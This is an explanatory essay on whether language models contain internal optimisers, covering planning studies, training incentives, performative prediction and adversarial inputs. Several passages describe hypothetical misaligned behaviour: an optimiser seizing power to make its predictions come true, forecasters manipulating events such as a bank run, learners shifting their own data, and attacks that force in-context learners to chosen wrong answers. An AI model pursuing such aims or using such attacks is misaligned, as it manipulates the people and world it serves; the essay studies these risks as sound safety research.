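The best-known example of planning in a language model comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to write word by word and choose a rhyming word only at the end of the line.

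To check, the researchers used a separate network that breaks activations down into features, each of which ideally responds to one concept. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) summarises the results. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing those features and adding one for "green" changed the last word, but only when done at the line break. In 25 other poems, injecting a planned word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. The interventions also changed the middle of the line so that it led up to the new ending.

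Anthropic found features for planned words in only about half the poems it examined. The model it studied, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had been through assistant training, so the result doesn't show that next-token training alone produces such plans.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for the same thing in open models but used a stricter definition. They say a model plans only if it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it both to write that word (forward planning) and to write a context in which the word fits (backward planning). Predicting a model's later words with a probe isn't enough, because this may be possible even if the model isn't planning. For example, if a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6, its future tokens are easy to guess.

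Their simplest test used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" because the word after it will be "accountant". They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All five did well when the answer was "a", the more common article. When it was "an", the two smallest models always got it wrong, and only the largest was right more than 80% of the time.

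Features for "accountant" were active before the models produced the article. Setting such features to zero made correct "an" answers less likely, and multiplying them by five corrected many failures, including some in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. These features acted mostly through other features that promote an article, not just by directly making "an" more likely. In this case, the model already represents the word after the article because that word determines which article it has to predict now.

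Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a true rhyme about 60% of the time, but it usually began the second line without a particular ending. Near the end of that line, it used the sound of the first line's ending to find a rhyming word. Changing the sound features at the end of the first line switched the rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models, but the new lines did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the old lines did. By Hanna and Ameisen's definition, this is forward planning without backward planning. They did see traces of further planning in the larger models, such as a feature for "night" that became active before the model wrote "in the night".

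Jacopin repeated the line-break experiment on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and did not find the plan. Interventions worked almost only at the last token before the rhyme. When he injected a word at the line break, it became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end did not change. Replacing all the activations at the line break with those from a matching poem that rhymed differently changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without any intervention. He treats these results as limiting how far Anthropic's finding extends rather than refuting it, because his models were far smaller and his main method could miss a plan stored in an unfamiliar form.

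Other researchers have also distinguished information that is present in a model from information the model uses. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that, in all three model families it studied, a coming rhyme becomes easier to read from the activations at the line break as models get larger. Whether changing those activations also changes the rhyme depends on the model. In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues developed simpler tests for rhymes and question answering that need no dictionary of features, and they shifted models' rhymes by adding a vector to the activations. Overall, planning increases with model size, but unevenly. Where researchers have traced it in open models, it mostly covers a few words.

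Training on fixed text may be part of the reason. If a model fails to predict "an", the text supplies it anyway, and "accountant" is then easy to predict, so the lack of planning increases the loss on only one token. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models face more pressure to plan when they have to continue from their own output, as they do in reinforcement learning. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the theory of such a case, in which a transformer explores a tree that it can't see in advance and has to learn when to branch and when to turn back. That transformer searches through a series of actions to obtain a reward, so the result is little evidence about what a base model does in a single forward pass.

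### Where learning to search breaks down

The evidence on the other side comes mainly from artificial problems. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), researchers trained small transformers to find connections in graphs, which are sets of points with links between them. They could generate as many graphs as they liked, so a shortage of examples could not explain a failure. With the right mix of training graphs, the networks learned to search.

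The networks kept a set of reachable points for every point in the graph, and each layer enlarged all these sets at once, whereas a conventional program would explore one path after another. If a point's set covers everything within two steps, merging it with the sets of the points it contains extends it to four steps, and the next merger extends it to eight. At that rate, six layers could cover 64 steps. The number of points within reach grows exponentially with the number of layers, so a fixed depth limits a search less severely than the chess example of moves and replies might suggest.

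The networks had difficulty learning to search larger graphs, and neither adding parameters nor letting them write out their steps fixed this. The paper concludes that making models bigger will not by itself lead to robust search. This supports the worry that gradient descent may fail to find a search procedure even when the network is large enough to carry one out. It is weaker evidence about whether large language models will learn to search, because they learn from far more varied material than graphs, and the 2026 results on planning show some improvement with size.

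### Which findings show a search for the best prediction

| Networks | Finding | What it serves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small transformers on number sequences | Repeated steps of gradient descent on the sequence so far | Prediction |
| Karvonen's chess-record model | Estimates of the board and the players' skill | Prediction, but with no sign of a search |
| Leela's policy network | Look-ahead along one or more lines of play | Finding good moves, which here is also good prediction |
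| Small transformers on graphs | Parallel search that training fails to extend to larger graphs | Finding a connection |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Rhyme words active before the line begins | The content of the poem |
| Qwen-3, up to 14 billion parameters | A later noun that determines the article; little planning of whole lines | The content, over short distances |
| LLaMa-7B | In-context learning that differs from fine-tuning | Neither shown |
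| Open models up to 2.6 billion parameters | No plan recovered at the line break | Neither shown |

Only the number-sequence networks clearly contain a direct optimiser for prediction. Their existence shows that training on prediction can produce one, but they work on a problem with one simple kind of hidden rule, and no study here has found a direct optimiser in a network trained on ordinary text.

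The planning results are harder to classify than the table suggests. A "rabbit" feature at the line break could be the poet's plan for the line, or it could equally be the model's guess about where the text is heading, with "habit" as a rival guess. As with the weak chess player, a clumsy poet would help distinguish the two. If the poem so far consisted of missed rhymes, a process that aimed to write a good poem would still prepare "rabbit", while one that aimed to predict the text would prepare for another missed rhyme.

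## What such an optimiser would aim at

A search for the best prediction could have at least three aims. The token aim is to give the next token as accurate a probability as possible, regardless of what happens afterwards. The text aim is to keep the penalty low over the whole text, so a worse prediction now is acceptable if it makes later ones easier. The world aim is to bring about a world in which the model's predictions come true. A commenter on *No, really, it predicts next tokens* described an extreme case of the world aim, in which an optimiser accepts a few wrong predictions at first so that it can seize power and eventually turn the universe into copies of itself that all predict correctly.

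*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a study of how people might use powerful predictors safely, treats an agent that minimises its loss and an agent that maximises long-run accuracy as separate hypotheses about what a language model might be. Its proposals assume a model that makes each output the best prediction it can and never picks an early output to make later ones easier to predict. Such a model would not turn the world into a supercomputer for making predictions, unless it were predicting an agent that would. The proposals need some assumption of this kind because, if we knew only that a model had learned to predict, we couldn't rule out any behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

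### Why steering never pays when the text is fixed

The main support for the token aim is that training is offline. The text is fixed, so the probabilities the network gives at position t affect only the loss on token t, not later tokens or the losses on them. If the network outputs probabilities other than its best estimate, its expected loss on token t rises by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, and its loss on later tokens does not fall.

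Suppose a speaker in a transcript will either continue a difficult argument, with probability 0.9, or start laughing, with probability 0.1. The next sentence of the argument will add 3 nats to the model's loss, and a row of "ha ha ha" will add only 0.1. The model can output these probabilities, or it can swap them to try to steer the text towards laughter. The table gives the expected penalties, first for offline training and then for training in which the model's own choice continues the text.

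| | States its belief | Steers towards laughter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed text: this token | 0.33 | 2.08 |
| Fixed text: next sentence | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| Fixed text: total | 3.04 | 4.79 |
| Model's own text: this token | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Model's own text: next sentence | 2.71 | 0.39 |
| Model's own text: total | 3.04 | 0.72 |

With fixed text, steering adds 1.75 nats and the next sentence is as hard to predict as before. When the model writes the text itself, steering removes most of the penalty.

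The 2023 post also argues that offline training does not push a model toward any goal about the world. During training, tokens keep arriving from a source the model cannot control. Training shapes a mathematical function from text to probabilities, and nothing in the loss refers to the particular computer that runs it. The world aim would also constrain the weights far more than the token aim does. A network with either aim has to work out which token is likely, but one with the world aim also has to estimate the state of the world, how different predictions would change it, and how those changes would affect its goal. Offline training does not reward this extra work.

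This is a good argument that training never rewards steering, but it doesn't show that training removes every optimiser with a wider aim. If an optimiser with the text aim understood that it could not change the text, it would do best by predicting honestly. Its outputs would then match those of an optimiser with the token aim, so both would have the same loss. They would behave differently only when the model was writing its own text. Wider aims would still be at a disadvantage during training. Any mistaken attempt to steer raises the loss, so gradient descent weakens whatever caused it, and the extra calculations take up weights that could have improved predictions.

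The author allowed for two other ways the argument might fail. First, training text is full of people choosing their words to get a particular response. A network might wrongly learn from this to influence its own input, and the loss might reward it because the outputs matched what those people wrote. Second, a model contains simulated characters who do care about the world, and some of their concerns might leak into the machinery the model uses for prediction.

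Even a wider aim would not automatically give the model a reason to stay switched on, as in the shut-off example. Each penalty is zero or more, so an optimiser minimising the total penalty would do best if the text ended at once. One minimising the average would have no general reason to prefer a longer text. An optimiser would value its own survival only if its criterion counted successful predictions, as the commenter's universe of copies does, and training doesn't use such a criterion.

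### A target at every token

*Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow*, a forum post by porby, gives a different reason to expect a narrow aim. Training immediately grades each of a predictor's outputs against a correct answer, so a predictor reading a thousand tokens gets a thousand grades. Over a whole training run it gets trillions, and each rules out some goals that the others would allow. An agent that learns a game from its final result gets only one grade for a long series of moves. To earn any reward, it has to learn moves that are valuable only for what they lead to, and many different internal goals could lead it to the same result.

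Porby concludes that a predictor of this kind would have no use for intermediate steps in the outside world, such as acquiring resources or changing its surroundings. Porby describes such an agent as "complete through shallowness": it satisfies whatever values it can be said to have by producing the right output, which is entirely under its control.

One commenter objected to describing a predictor in terms of rewards and utilities, because those normally apply to states of the world. Porby replied that an agent's own behaviour is part of the world. Developers who train robots often reward intermediate steps, such as moving in the right direction, as well as reaching the goal. With a suitable reward for every output, reinforcement learning could change the weights in roughly the same way as training on prediction. On this view, the name of the training method matters less than how long the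 reward is delayed and how much freedom the model has in the meantime.

The argument is strongest for inputs like those in training. Porby acknowledges that the grades constrain behaviour much less on other inputs, so an optimiser with the wrong goal could remain after training if it predicted familiar text very well. This might happen if the network used an internal process for only part of its work, and that process got feedback more like a game player's than a predictor's. The process could then learn to take intermediate steps within a single forward pass. Porby calls this path "hard and unnatural" but perhaps not impossible. Among other things, the process would have to outperform every alternative that fits the grades more closely, and gradient descent would have to be able to reach it despite the extra complexity.

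Porby also expects that when a predictor with little tendency towards intermediate steps goes wrong on unfamiliar inputs, it will mostly produce nonsense, such as badly calibrated probabilities that serve no goal. The essay has no experiments to support this, and porby asked other people to run some.

A shallow predictor, one that optimises only for predicting the next token, can still produce text that reflects long-term planning. A commenter imagined a model that simulates a committee of ten clever people talking at a thousand times normal speed, with access to a computer network. The committee could make and carry out plans even if the model running it was shallow. Porby agreed, and treated a shallow predictor as necessary but not sufficient for one route to safety.

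### Computing now for later tokens

The offline argument covers a network's outputs but not its internal calculations. A transformer keeps the activations it computes at each position, and later positions can use them through attention, so the penalty for a late token can change how the network computes at an early one.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, make this precise by treating the weights at each position as if they were separate. The gradient of the whole loss is then

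∇L = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∇θᵢ ℓⱼ

where θᵢ stands for the weights at position i and ℓⱼ for the loss at position j. When j equals i, the term improves the current prediction. When j is larger, it improves the current calculation for the sake of a later prediction. Wu and colleagues call it pre-caching when a network computes something of no use now because it will help later. Their alternative explanation, breadcrumbs, is that whatever helps most with the current token also happens to help with later ones.

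To see whether transformers can learn pre-caching, Wu and colleagues designed a task that requires it. At each step the network reads a random number x and a switch. Usually the right output is x, but with probability p the switch changes it to the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. A two-layer network has trouble calculating ten sines at once, so it does better to calculate each one when its number arrives, even though the answer at that step never includes that sine.

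Ordinary training produced networks that did this. With p at 0.3, their loss (divided by p) was 0.003. The researchers then trained other networks "myopically", by stopping the loss on later outputs from changing earlier calculations. These had a loss of 1.03, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. Even with p at 0.01, when a given sine has about a 90% chance of never being needed, the ordinary network calculated the sines in advance. Its loss was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic one.

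With ordinary language the difference was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the design of GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, and measured the loss in nats per token:

| Network | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Optimised for the current token only, reading activations stored by the ordinary network | 3.26 |
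| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Earlier tokens improve the ordinary network's predictions by 2.05 nats, and they improve the myopic network's by 1.93 nats even though it doesn't prepare for later tokens. Preparing for later tokens also barely worsens the ordinary network's prediction of the current one, since a network that ignores the future entirely does only 0.02 nats better. So breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in a model of this size.

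Pre-caching became more important in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. But Wu and colleagues started those models from checkpoints produced by ordinary training, so part of the gap may reflect the difficulty of unlearning what the models had learned before. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) finds that the amount of preparation also depends on the task. On one kind of data, the calculations before an output carried information mainly about the next few tokens, while on a task that required more planning ahead, they carried a good deal of information about later tokens.

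These results mean that offline training favours something close to the text aim inside the network, rather than exactly the token aim. The network can prepare to predict text that is already there, even if this makes its current prediction slightly worse, but it gains nothing by trying to change that text. The 2023 post claimed that the best goal for a network's internal machinery was to model the text for "the next and only the next token", because a strategic choice now could never make later predictions easier. That is true of the probabilities the network outputs, because training never feeds them back into the text. But stored activations can make later predictions easier, and training rewards them for doing so.

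### The comparison with evolution

A commenter in the 2023 thread rejected the premise, shared by all these arguments, that an inner optimiser's goals can be inferred from the loss. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet people rarely have that goal in mind. They value things such as reputation, honour and kindness, which began as useful rules of thumb and became goals in their own right. Similarly, the commenter argued, a network trained on prediction would develop habits of thought about the subjects in its training text, and those habits could become goals that had little to do with prediction. A mathematician at work, for instance, doesn't think "I need to do good maths". The commenter also doubted that the optimiser would simply adopt the goals of a simulated character, any more than an actor takes on the values of a part.

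The author replied that, whatever the optimiser's goal was, pursuing it for a single forward pass would have to produce a good prediction of one token, and that such a goal would be unlikely to extend to long-range effects on the world. The author did not claim that the optimiser would represent the loss as its goal. Training would remove any goal that pulled outputs away from good predictions. The author also applied the comparison with evolution differently, matching training to evolution and the simulated character's goals to human goals. A goal might still go wrong only on rare inputs, either because training had corrected it everywhere else or because seeing what the goal implied took unusual insight. The author considered this unlikely but called it perhaps the biggest potential weakness in the argument.

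The commenter is right that networks with different goals could all reach a low loss. In the number-sequence networks described earlier, the internal search used a slightly different criterion from the trained objective, as the comparison with evolution would suggest. That criterion was still about the sequence, but one simple kind of network is little evidence of how far a large network's goals might differ from its trained objective.

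Natural selection and gradient descent also differ in the feedback they provide. Natural selection acts on whole lives, in which people have decades to affect the world and many ways of leaving more descendants. Gradient descent adjusts a predictor's weights using its score on every token, and during offline training the predictor affects nothing. Goals about the world were useful to our ancestors because acting on the world helped them reproduce. A predictor needs to represent the world and the goals of the people in it, but it gets no comparable benefit from having such goals itself. The commenter's conclusion is therefore less likely for a base model than it was for humans, but still possible, because goals with no effect on training performance could arise by accident.

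### When a forecast changes the event

All of this depends on the text staying fixed whatever the model predicts. The proof that honest forecasting is optimal under a logarithmic penalty depends on the same condition. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on such penalties assumes a forecast cannot influence the event, and that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

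Suppose instead that announcing a probability r makes an event happen with probability 0.2 + 0.7r. There is one announcement that comes true exactly:

r = 0.2 + 0.7r, so r = 0.2/0.3 ≈ 0.667

Its expected log score, which is minus the expected penalty, is −0.64. If the forecaster announces 0.95, the event happens with probability 0.865, so the announcement is off by 8.5 percentage points, but its expected score is better, at −0.45.

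The penalty again splits into entropy and divergence. With the honest announcement, the entropy is 0.64 nats and the divergence is zero. Announcing 0.95 lowers the entropy to 0.40 nats, because the event is now closer to certain, and adds a divergence of 0.05 nats for the exaggeration. In the earlier proof, no announcement could affect the entropy. Here the forecaster can lower it by exaggerating, which reduces the total penalty from 0.64 to 0.45 nats.

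Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that this is the normal result. They call a forecast a fixed point if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it. For any strictly proper penalty, they construct a case with exactly one fixed point where another forecast scores better. They also prove that if forecasts' influence on events varies smoothly and has no special structure, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, setting aside forecasts that give some outcome zero probability. Their results cover the logarithmic penalty used to train language models.

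Some situations have several fixed points. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly based on the forecast. With the formula they chose for how the forecast affects the chance of a run, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate once readers have reacted. Under the logarithmic penalty, the average penalty is 0.67 nats for the 60% forecast and 0.33 for each of the other two. A forecaster that optimised only its score would therefore prefer 10% or 90% to 60%, but would be indifferent between those two, even though the bank would probably survive in one case and fail in the other.

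Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts over five outcomes with random influence on events, using a penalty based on squared errors. In the 948 runs that finished, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.100. With two outcomes, changing the penalty can make the error as small as one likes, but the penalties that do this make accuracy matter vastly more for some probabilities than for others. With three or more outcomes, no proper penalty can keep the error that small for every possible influence of a given strength. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper penalties can reward experts for manipulating events, and proposed a simple class of penalties for two outcomes that avoids the problem.

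These results describe what a forecaster would do if it chose its forecast with the effects in mind. They don't show whether a learning method would produce such a forecaster. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a method that repeatedly adjusts the forecast to fit the current probabilities of events, treating those probabilities as given, will tend towards a fixed point under suitable conditions. In the example above, a forecaster that starts at 0.5 sees the event happen 55% of the time and moves to 0.55. The event then happens 58.5% of the time, and the forecasts keep rising towards 0.667. They don't approach 0.95, because no step rewards the forecaster for changing the event's probability.

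The distinction applies to language models because their predictions can influence later training data. People publish text written with the models' help, and developers may train later models on it. But the text is fixed during each training run, so this loop alone should lead towards self-consistent predictions, without favouring those that make the world easier to predict.

### Learners that shift their own data

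Experiments with simple learners suggest that this protection depends on details of the training method. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied systems that could improve their scores by changing their own future data. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would raise the score, and hidden if the learner would not pick up that behaviour even with enough capacity and training.

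In one test, a learner repeatedly predicted two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the right prediction for each was zero. But if the learner predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stopped being random at the next step and was easy to predict. Doing this immediately added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error but reduced the error later. Ordinary gradient descent almost never learned to do it, because each update was based only on the current error.

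Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which several learners train side by side and the program regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. They kept the same measure of performance, but learners in large populations often adopted the trick. A learner that had given up accuracy earlier now faced easier data, so it did well in the comparison and the program copied it.

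Another test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's score by one point. Always defecting therefore earns −0.5 per round, and always cooperating earns 0. The experimenters set the learning algorithm to maximise only the current round's score, so it should have learned to defect. Adding population-based training often led it to cooperate instead.

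Even without population-based training, Q-learning, a common reinforcement-learning method, failed this test in three of five runs, cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action. The agent usually repeated its last move, so cooperation mostly followed cooperation and defection mostly followed defection. This could make cooperating look about as good as defecting, even though no part of the algorithm planned ahead. A learner scored only on immediate reward can therefore behave as if it had a long-term aim, although in this setting its actions changed its later data.

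The researchers also built a simulated news recommender, in which showing an article increased a reader's interest in similar ones and affected whether that reader kept using the service. Population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but readers' interests changed more and faster, and the audience narrowed more quickly. The extra shift appeared only among learners with accuracy above 60%. Moving learners between separate copies of the environment, so that they did not benefit from changes they caused, largely solved the problem in the two simple tests but did not work well in the recommender.

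Krueger and colleagues describe offline training as a common but "potentially brittle" way to hide such incentives. If a base model is trained once on text that really is fixed, there is no such incentive for training to reveal. Decisions made around training could still introduce one. If a company releases several versions of a model, watches how people respond, and builds the next version from the most successful one, its choices work like the outer loop in population-based training. They could favour a model that had changed its users in ways that made it more successful, even though each version was trained only on prediction. This is an inference from toy experiments, which don't show how strong the effect would be.

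### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning removes the offline premise directly. The model writes a text, each token it picks becomes part of the input for the next, and a reward arrives at the end. In the simplest method, the change to the weights is proportional to

R(x) × Σ ∇ ln q(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where x is the text the model wrote, R(x) is its reward, and q is the probability the model gave to each token. The reward for the whole text multiplies the term for every token in it. If an opening sentence tends to lead to a high reward 200 tokens later, training makes that opening more likely, however poor a prediction it was of what a person would have written. In most reinforcement learning this is the intended effect. As Krueger and colleagues observe, the field typically encourages learners to change their own future data when that raises their reward.

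This training grades the model late and gives it plenty of freedom before the grade arrives. porby's argument depends on a predictor having neither feature. According to the 2023 post, the break with offline training would probably not matter much. Fine-tuning would mostly change which characters the model simulates, and any underlying optimiser would shift towards modelling characters that earn approval. That may be a fair description of light fine-tuning on short replies. It becomes less convincing as training goes on for longer and rewards the results of long tasks, because the model then learns more from the consequences of its own actions.

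Reinforcement learning would not necessarily give a model the world aim, because it usually rewards something other than accurate prediction. A search previously used for prediction might instead be used to gain approval or succeed at a task. How far ahead it learned to look would depend partly on the reward. If people rate single replies, training favours openings that lead to a well-rated reply. If they rate whole conversations, training can also favour replies that change what the person says next.

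## How an adversarial input would disturb the optimiser

An optimiser that aims only at accurate prediction can still predict badly. But to call a prediction bad, we need to know which prediction would have been right, and the training text doesn't determine that for an input unlike anything in it.

### What counts as right on an unfamiliar input

The training loss is an average over the training text. If D(x) is the share of cases in which the text so far is x, then

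L = Σ D(x) × (average penalty after x)

A context x that never appears has D(x) = 0, so the probabilities the network gives after it don't affect the loss. Two networks with identical losses could give opposite answers there. In practice, a network uses the same weights for every input, so training on ordinary text does affect its output on strange text, but training never corrects that output against an actual next token.

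A commenter on *No, really, it predicts next tokens* asked what the post was claiming about such cases. If an input occurred often in training, heavy optimisation gives us reason to expect the model's probabilities to roughly match what followed it. The same probably holds for similar inputs. But the commenter could not see what the "right next token" would be after a sequence that had never occurred, even in a slightly different form.

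The commenter considered one way to define the right next-token probabilities. We could imagine that counterfactual versions of the people and other processes behind internet text produced an unlimited amount more of it, so that every possible sequence eventually appeared. The right probabilities after a given sequence would then match how often each token followed it. The commenter called this idea vague and, as a claim about what models do, "clearly not true literally".

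The vagueness of the imagined text is a serious problem. A garbled sequence might come from a damaged file, accidental key presses or someone testing a language model, and each source would lead to a different continuation. We have no basis for deciding how common each source should be in the imagined text. The other complaint, that models don't always match the imagined frequencies, matters less here. If they always did, they would have no adversarial inputs, and a standard of correctness has to be something that models can miss.

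Another proposal comes from a forum discussion of GPT-3, an OpenAI model released in 2020. On this view, a model's output on a new input should be the best guess about the training distribution that its knowledge and reasoning abilities allow. Its proponent offered this as a rule of thumb for predicting GPT-3's behaviour and thought that many apparent errors made sense after a closer look at the training text. For example, a sloppy answer may be a good prediction of what follows a sloppy question. The view's weakness is that we need independent evidence of the model's knowledge. Otherwise we can explain any output as the best guess of a model with slightly less knowledge.

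A direct optimiser for prediction would have a more definite standard, the weighted average of its explanations' predictions. It can compute this average for any input, but it can become very confident in one explanation even when none of them fits the text well. Suppose the search considers two explanations that are equally plausible beforehand and give the text probabilities of e⁻⁵⁰⁰ and e⁻⁵¹⁰. The weights must add up to one, so the first gets 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁰), or 99.995%. The true explanation might have given the text a probability of e⁻³⁰⁰, but it gets no weight if the search never considers it. The output would then follow from the optimiser's beliefs and still be a poor prediction.

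### One small problem and four ways to get it wrong

In regression, a known rule can fix the right answer for every input, which makes errors easier to trace. Suppose a network has to fit y = wx to four examples, each with x = 1 and y = 2, and then give the value of y for x = 3. Least squares chooses the w with the smallest total squared error:

w = Σxy / Σx² = 8/4 = 2

The answer is therefore 6. A network with an internal optimiser might do this in stages, with early layers turning the tokens into examples and later layers searching for a good w according to some criterion. Something in the network also has to determine whether this search runs or a learned shortcut supplies the answer. An adversarial input could interfere at any of these points.

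**Reading the context.** Suppose the examples arrive as the sequence 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, and the early layers pair every number with the next. The number-sequence networks described earlier made this mistake when the format was unfamiliar. The network now has the four real examples, three false ones with x = 2 and y = 1, and another false one with x = 2 and y = 3. The sums of xy and x² are both 20, so w = 1 and the answer is 3. The later layers have calculated correctly from the wrong set of examples. In ordinary text, a missing quotation mark might make a network attribute a remark to the wrong speaker and then accurately predict what that person would say next.

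**Searching for an explanation.** The search can fail even when the network reads its examples correctly. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 changes w at each step by

0.1 × (Σxy − w × Σx²)

With the original examples, w goes from 0 to 0.8, then 1.28, then 1.57, and on towards 2. If we replace one of them with x = 10 and y = 20, the data still obey the same rule, and exact least squares still gives w = 2. But Σx² rises from 4 to 103, and the step size that suited small inputs is now far too big. The first step takes w to 20.6 and the second takes it to −171, which makes the answer about −513. Such an error can be enormous, and its direction depends on when the search stops. It is also an error by the optimiser's own criterion, under which w = 2 scores much better.

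The search can find the best answer according to a criterion that is wrong for the input. If one y in the original examples is raised from 2 to 34, Σxy becomes 40, so w = 10 and the answer is 30. The old value, w = 2, still fits three of the four examples perfectly, but its squared error on the fourth is 32², or 1,024. With w = 10 the network fits none of them, but its total squared error is lower, at 3 × 8² + 24² = 768.

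Squared error is a sensible criterion when the noise follows a bell curve, since large errors are then very rare, but a bad one when somebody may have corrupted an example. Minimising the sum of the absolute errors instead would keep the answer at 6, because that sum is 32 for w = 2 and 48 for w = 10.

When the criterion is at fault, searching for longer makes the answer worse:

| Steps of gradient descent | Answer, original examples | Answer, one y raised by 32 |
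| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.4 | 12 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 19.2 |
| 3 | 4.7 | 23.5 |
| Search runs to the end | 6 | 30 |

An attacker can also choose which wrong answer the optimiser gives. Changing one y value changes the final answer by three quarters as much, so lowering that y by 48 would lower the answer by 36, to −30.

An adversarial input could make the network switch to the wrong method. Suppose the training data contained so many doubling tables that the network learned a shortcut for them, and it fits w only when it detects some other pattern. Four examples with x = 1 and y = 3, laid out like a doubling table, might set off the shortcut. For x = 3, the network would then answer 6, as it normally does for doubling tables, whereas fitting the examples would give 9.

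The opposite mistake is to start a search that predicting the text doesn't require. For example, if the text records a weak chess player's game, an adversarial input might trigger a search for the winning move. The model would then predict a better move than the player is likely to make.

The commenter in the 2023 thread who expected this switch to have adversarial examples reasoned that the machinery for pursuing a goal has to be fairly complicated, so it is unlikely to arise by accident, but that a single stray activation might be enough to turn it on once it exists. How much this matters depends on how common such inputs are. The commenter compared a rate of 10⁻⁹, at which a model would occasionally run into one, with a rate of 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, at which it never would. At the first rate, a trillion inputs would include about a thousand of them. The commenter had no measurement of the actual rate.

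The decision can also come after the search. In the "forgotten" chess puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues studied, Leela's middle layers found the right move and its late layers replaced it with a safer one.

### Attacks on networks that learn in context

Trained networks are vulnerable to corrupted examples in much the same way. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) attacked small transformers trained on regression problems. Each x was a list of 20 numbers, and a network had to infer a hidden weight for each number from 40 noise-free examples. The attacker could change the x, the y or both in a few examples, and tried to make the network give a particular wrong answer.

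The simplest network had one attention layer without the softmax, the kind that learns to perform a single step of gradient descent. Anwar and colleagues proved that an attacker can make it give any answer the attacker wants by replacing any one example. The network's answer is a sum with one term for each example, and each term is proportional to that example's y. Nothing limits the size of a term, so one can outweigh all the rest. The attacker needs to choose only the x or only the y of the replaced example, and the other can be ordinary.

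Their proof applies at every point in an idealised version of training, so more training of the same sort would not remove the weakness. They trace it to the algorithm the network has learned, which generalises well but cannot detect and discard outliers. Exact least squares has the same weakness.

They also tested transformers with GPT-2's architecture, using gradients to find the most effective changes. In an eight-layer network, changing the x of a single example brought the answer very close to the attacker's target. When they changed only y values, they usually had to change several examples, so these networks resisted the attack in the small problem above better than the one-layer network did.

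Adding layers did not consistently make the networks more robust. Longer contexts helped when the attacker could change a fixed number of examples, but not when the attacker could change a fixed proportion. The same happens in the small problem if it has 40 examples instead of four. Raising one y by 32 then moves the answer only from 6 to 8.4, but raising ten of them by 32 moves it to 30, as raising one of four did.

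Training on attacked examples worked much better. Networks trained against attacks on three examples also withstood many attacks on seven. Adding 100,000 steps of this training to 500,000 ordinary ones worked about as well as training on attacks from the start. Training against changes to x reduced accuracy on clean problems only a little, and training against changes to y reduced it somewhat more. The design of these networks therefore allows a more robust method. Ordinary training probably doesn't produce one because its examples are never corrupt, so resistance to corruption doesn't improve a network's training performance.

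Anwar and colleagues then tried attacks designed for one network on others. If two networks use the same algorithm, an attack on one should push both to the same wrong answer. Attacks usually transferred between copies of a three-layer or six-layer network that had started training from different random weights. They transferred badly between copies of larger networks, although those copies were about equally accurate on ordinary problems.

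Attacks designed for a single step of gradient descent made the GPT-2-style networks' answers much less accurate but did not bring them close to the attacker's target. Attacks designed for exact least squares led only some of these networks to answers similar to those of least squares. Attacks designed for the networks themselves made their answers differ considerably from those of least squares.

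These results suggest that larger networks use different methods from the textbook algorithms, and perhaps from one another. The evidence is indirect, because the experiments did not examine the networks' internal calculations. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that two networks might run the same algorithm with different settings. Either way, networks that give similar answers to familiar problems can respond very differently to the same adversarial input. So even if we knew that a language model used an internal search to predict ordinary text well, we would know little about the particular mistakes it would make under attack.

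### Picking the best-looking candidate

Searching among many candidates adds a further source of error. Suppose a search considers 100 explanations that are all equally good, but its estimate of each one's quality includes some independent, normally distributed noise. It will pick whichever has the luckiest noise. On average, that explanation looks about 2.5 standard deviations better than it really is. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse, and it gets worse as the number of candidates grows:

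| Equally good candidates | Average overrating of the winner, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

Searching still finds a good explanation, but the optimiser ends up too confident in it. If the candidates' true quality varies as much as the noise does, the best-looking of 100 is, on average, 1.8 standard deviations better than a typical candidate and overrated by another 1.8.

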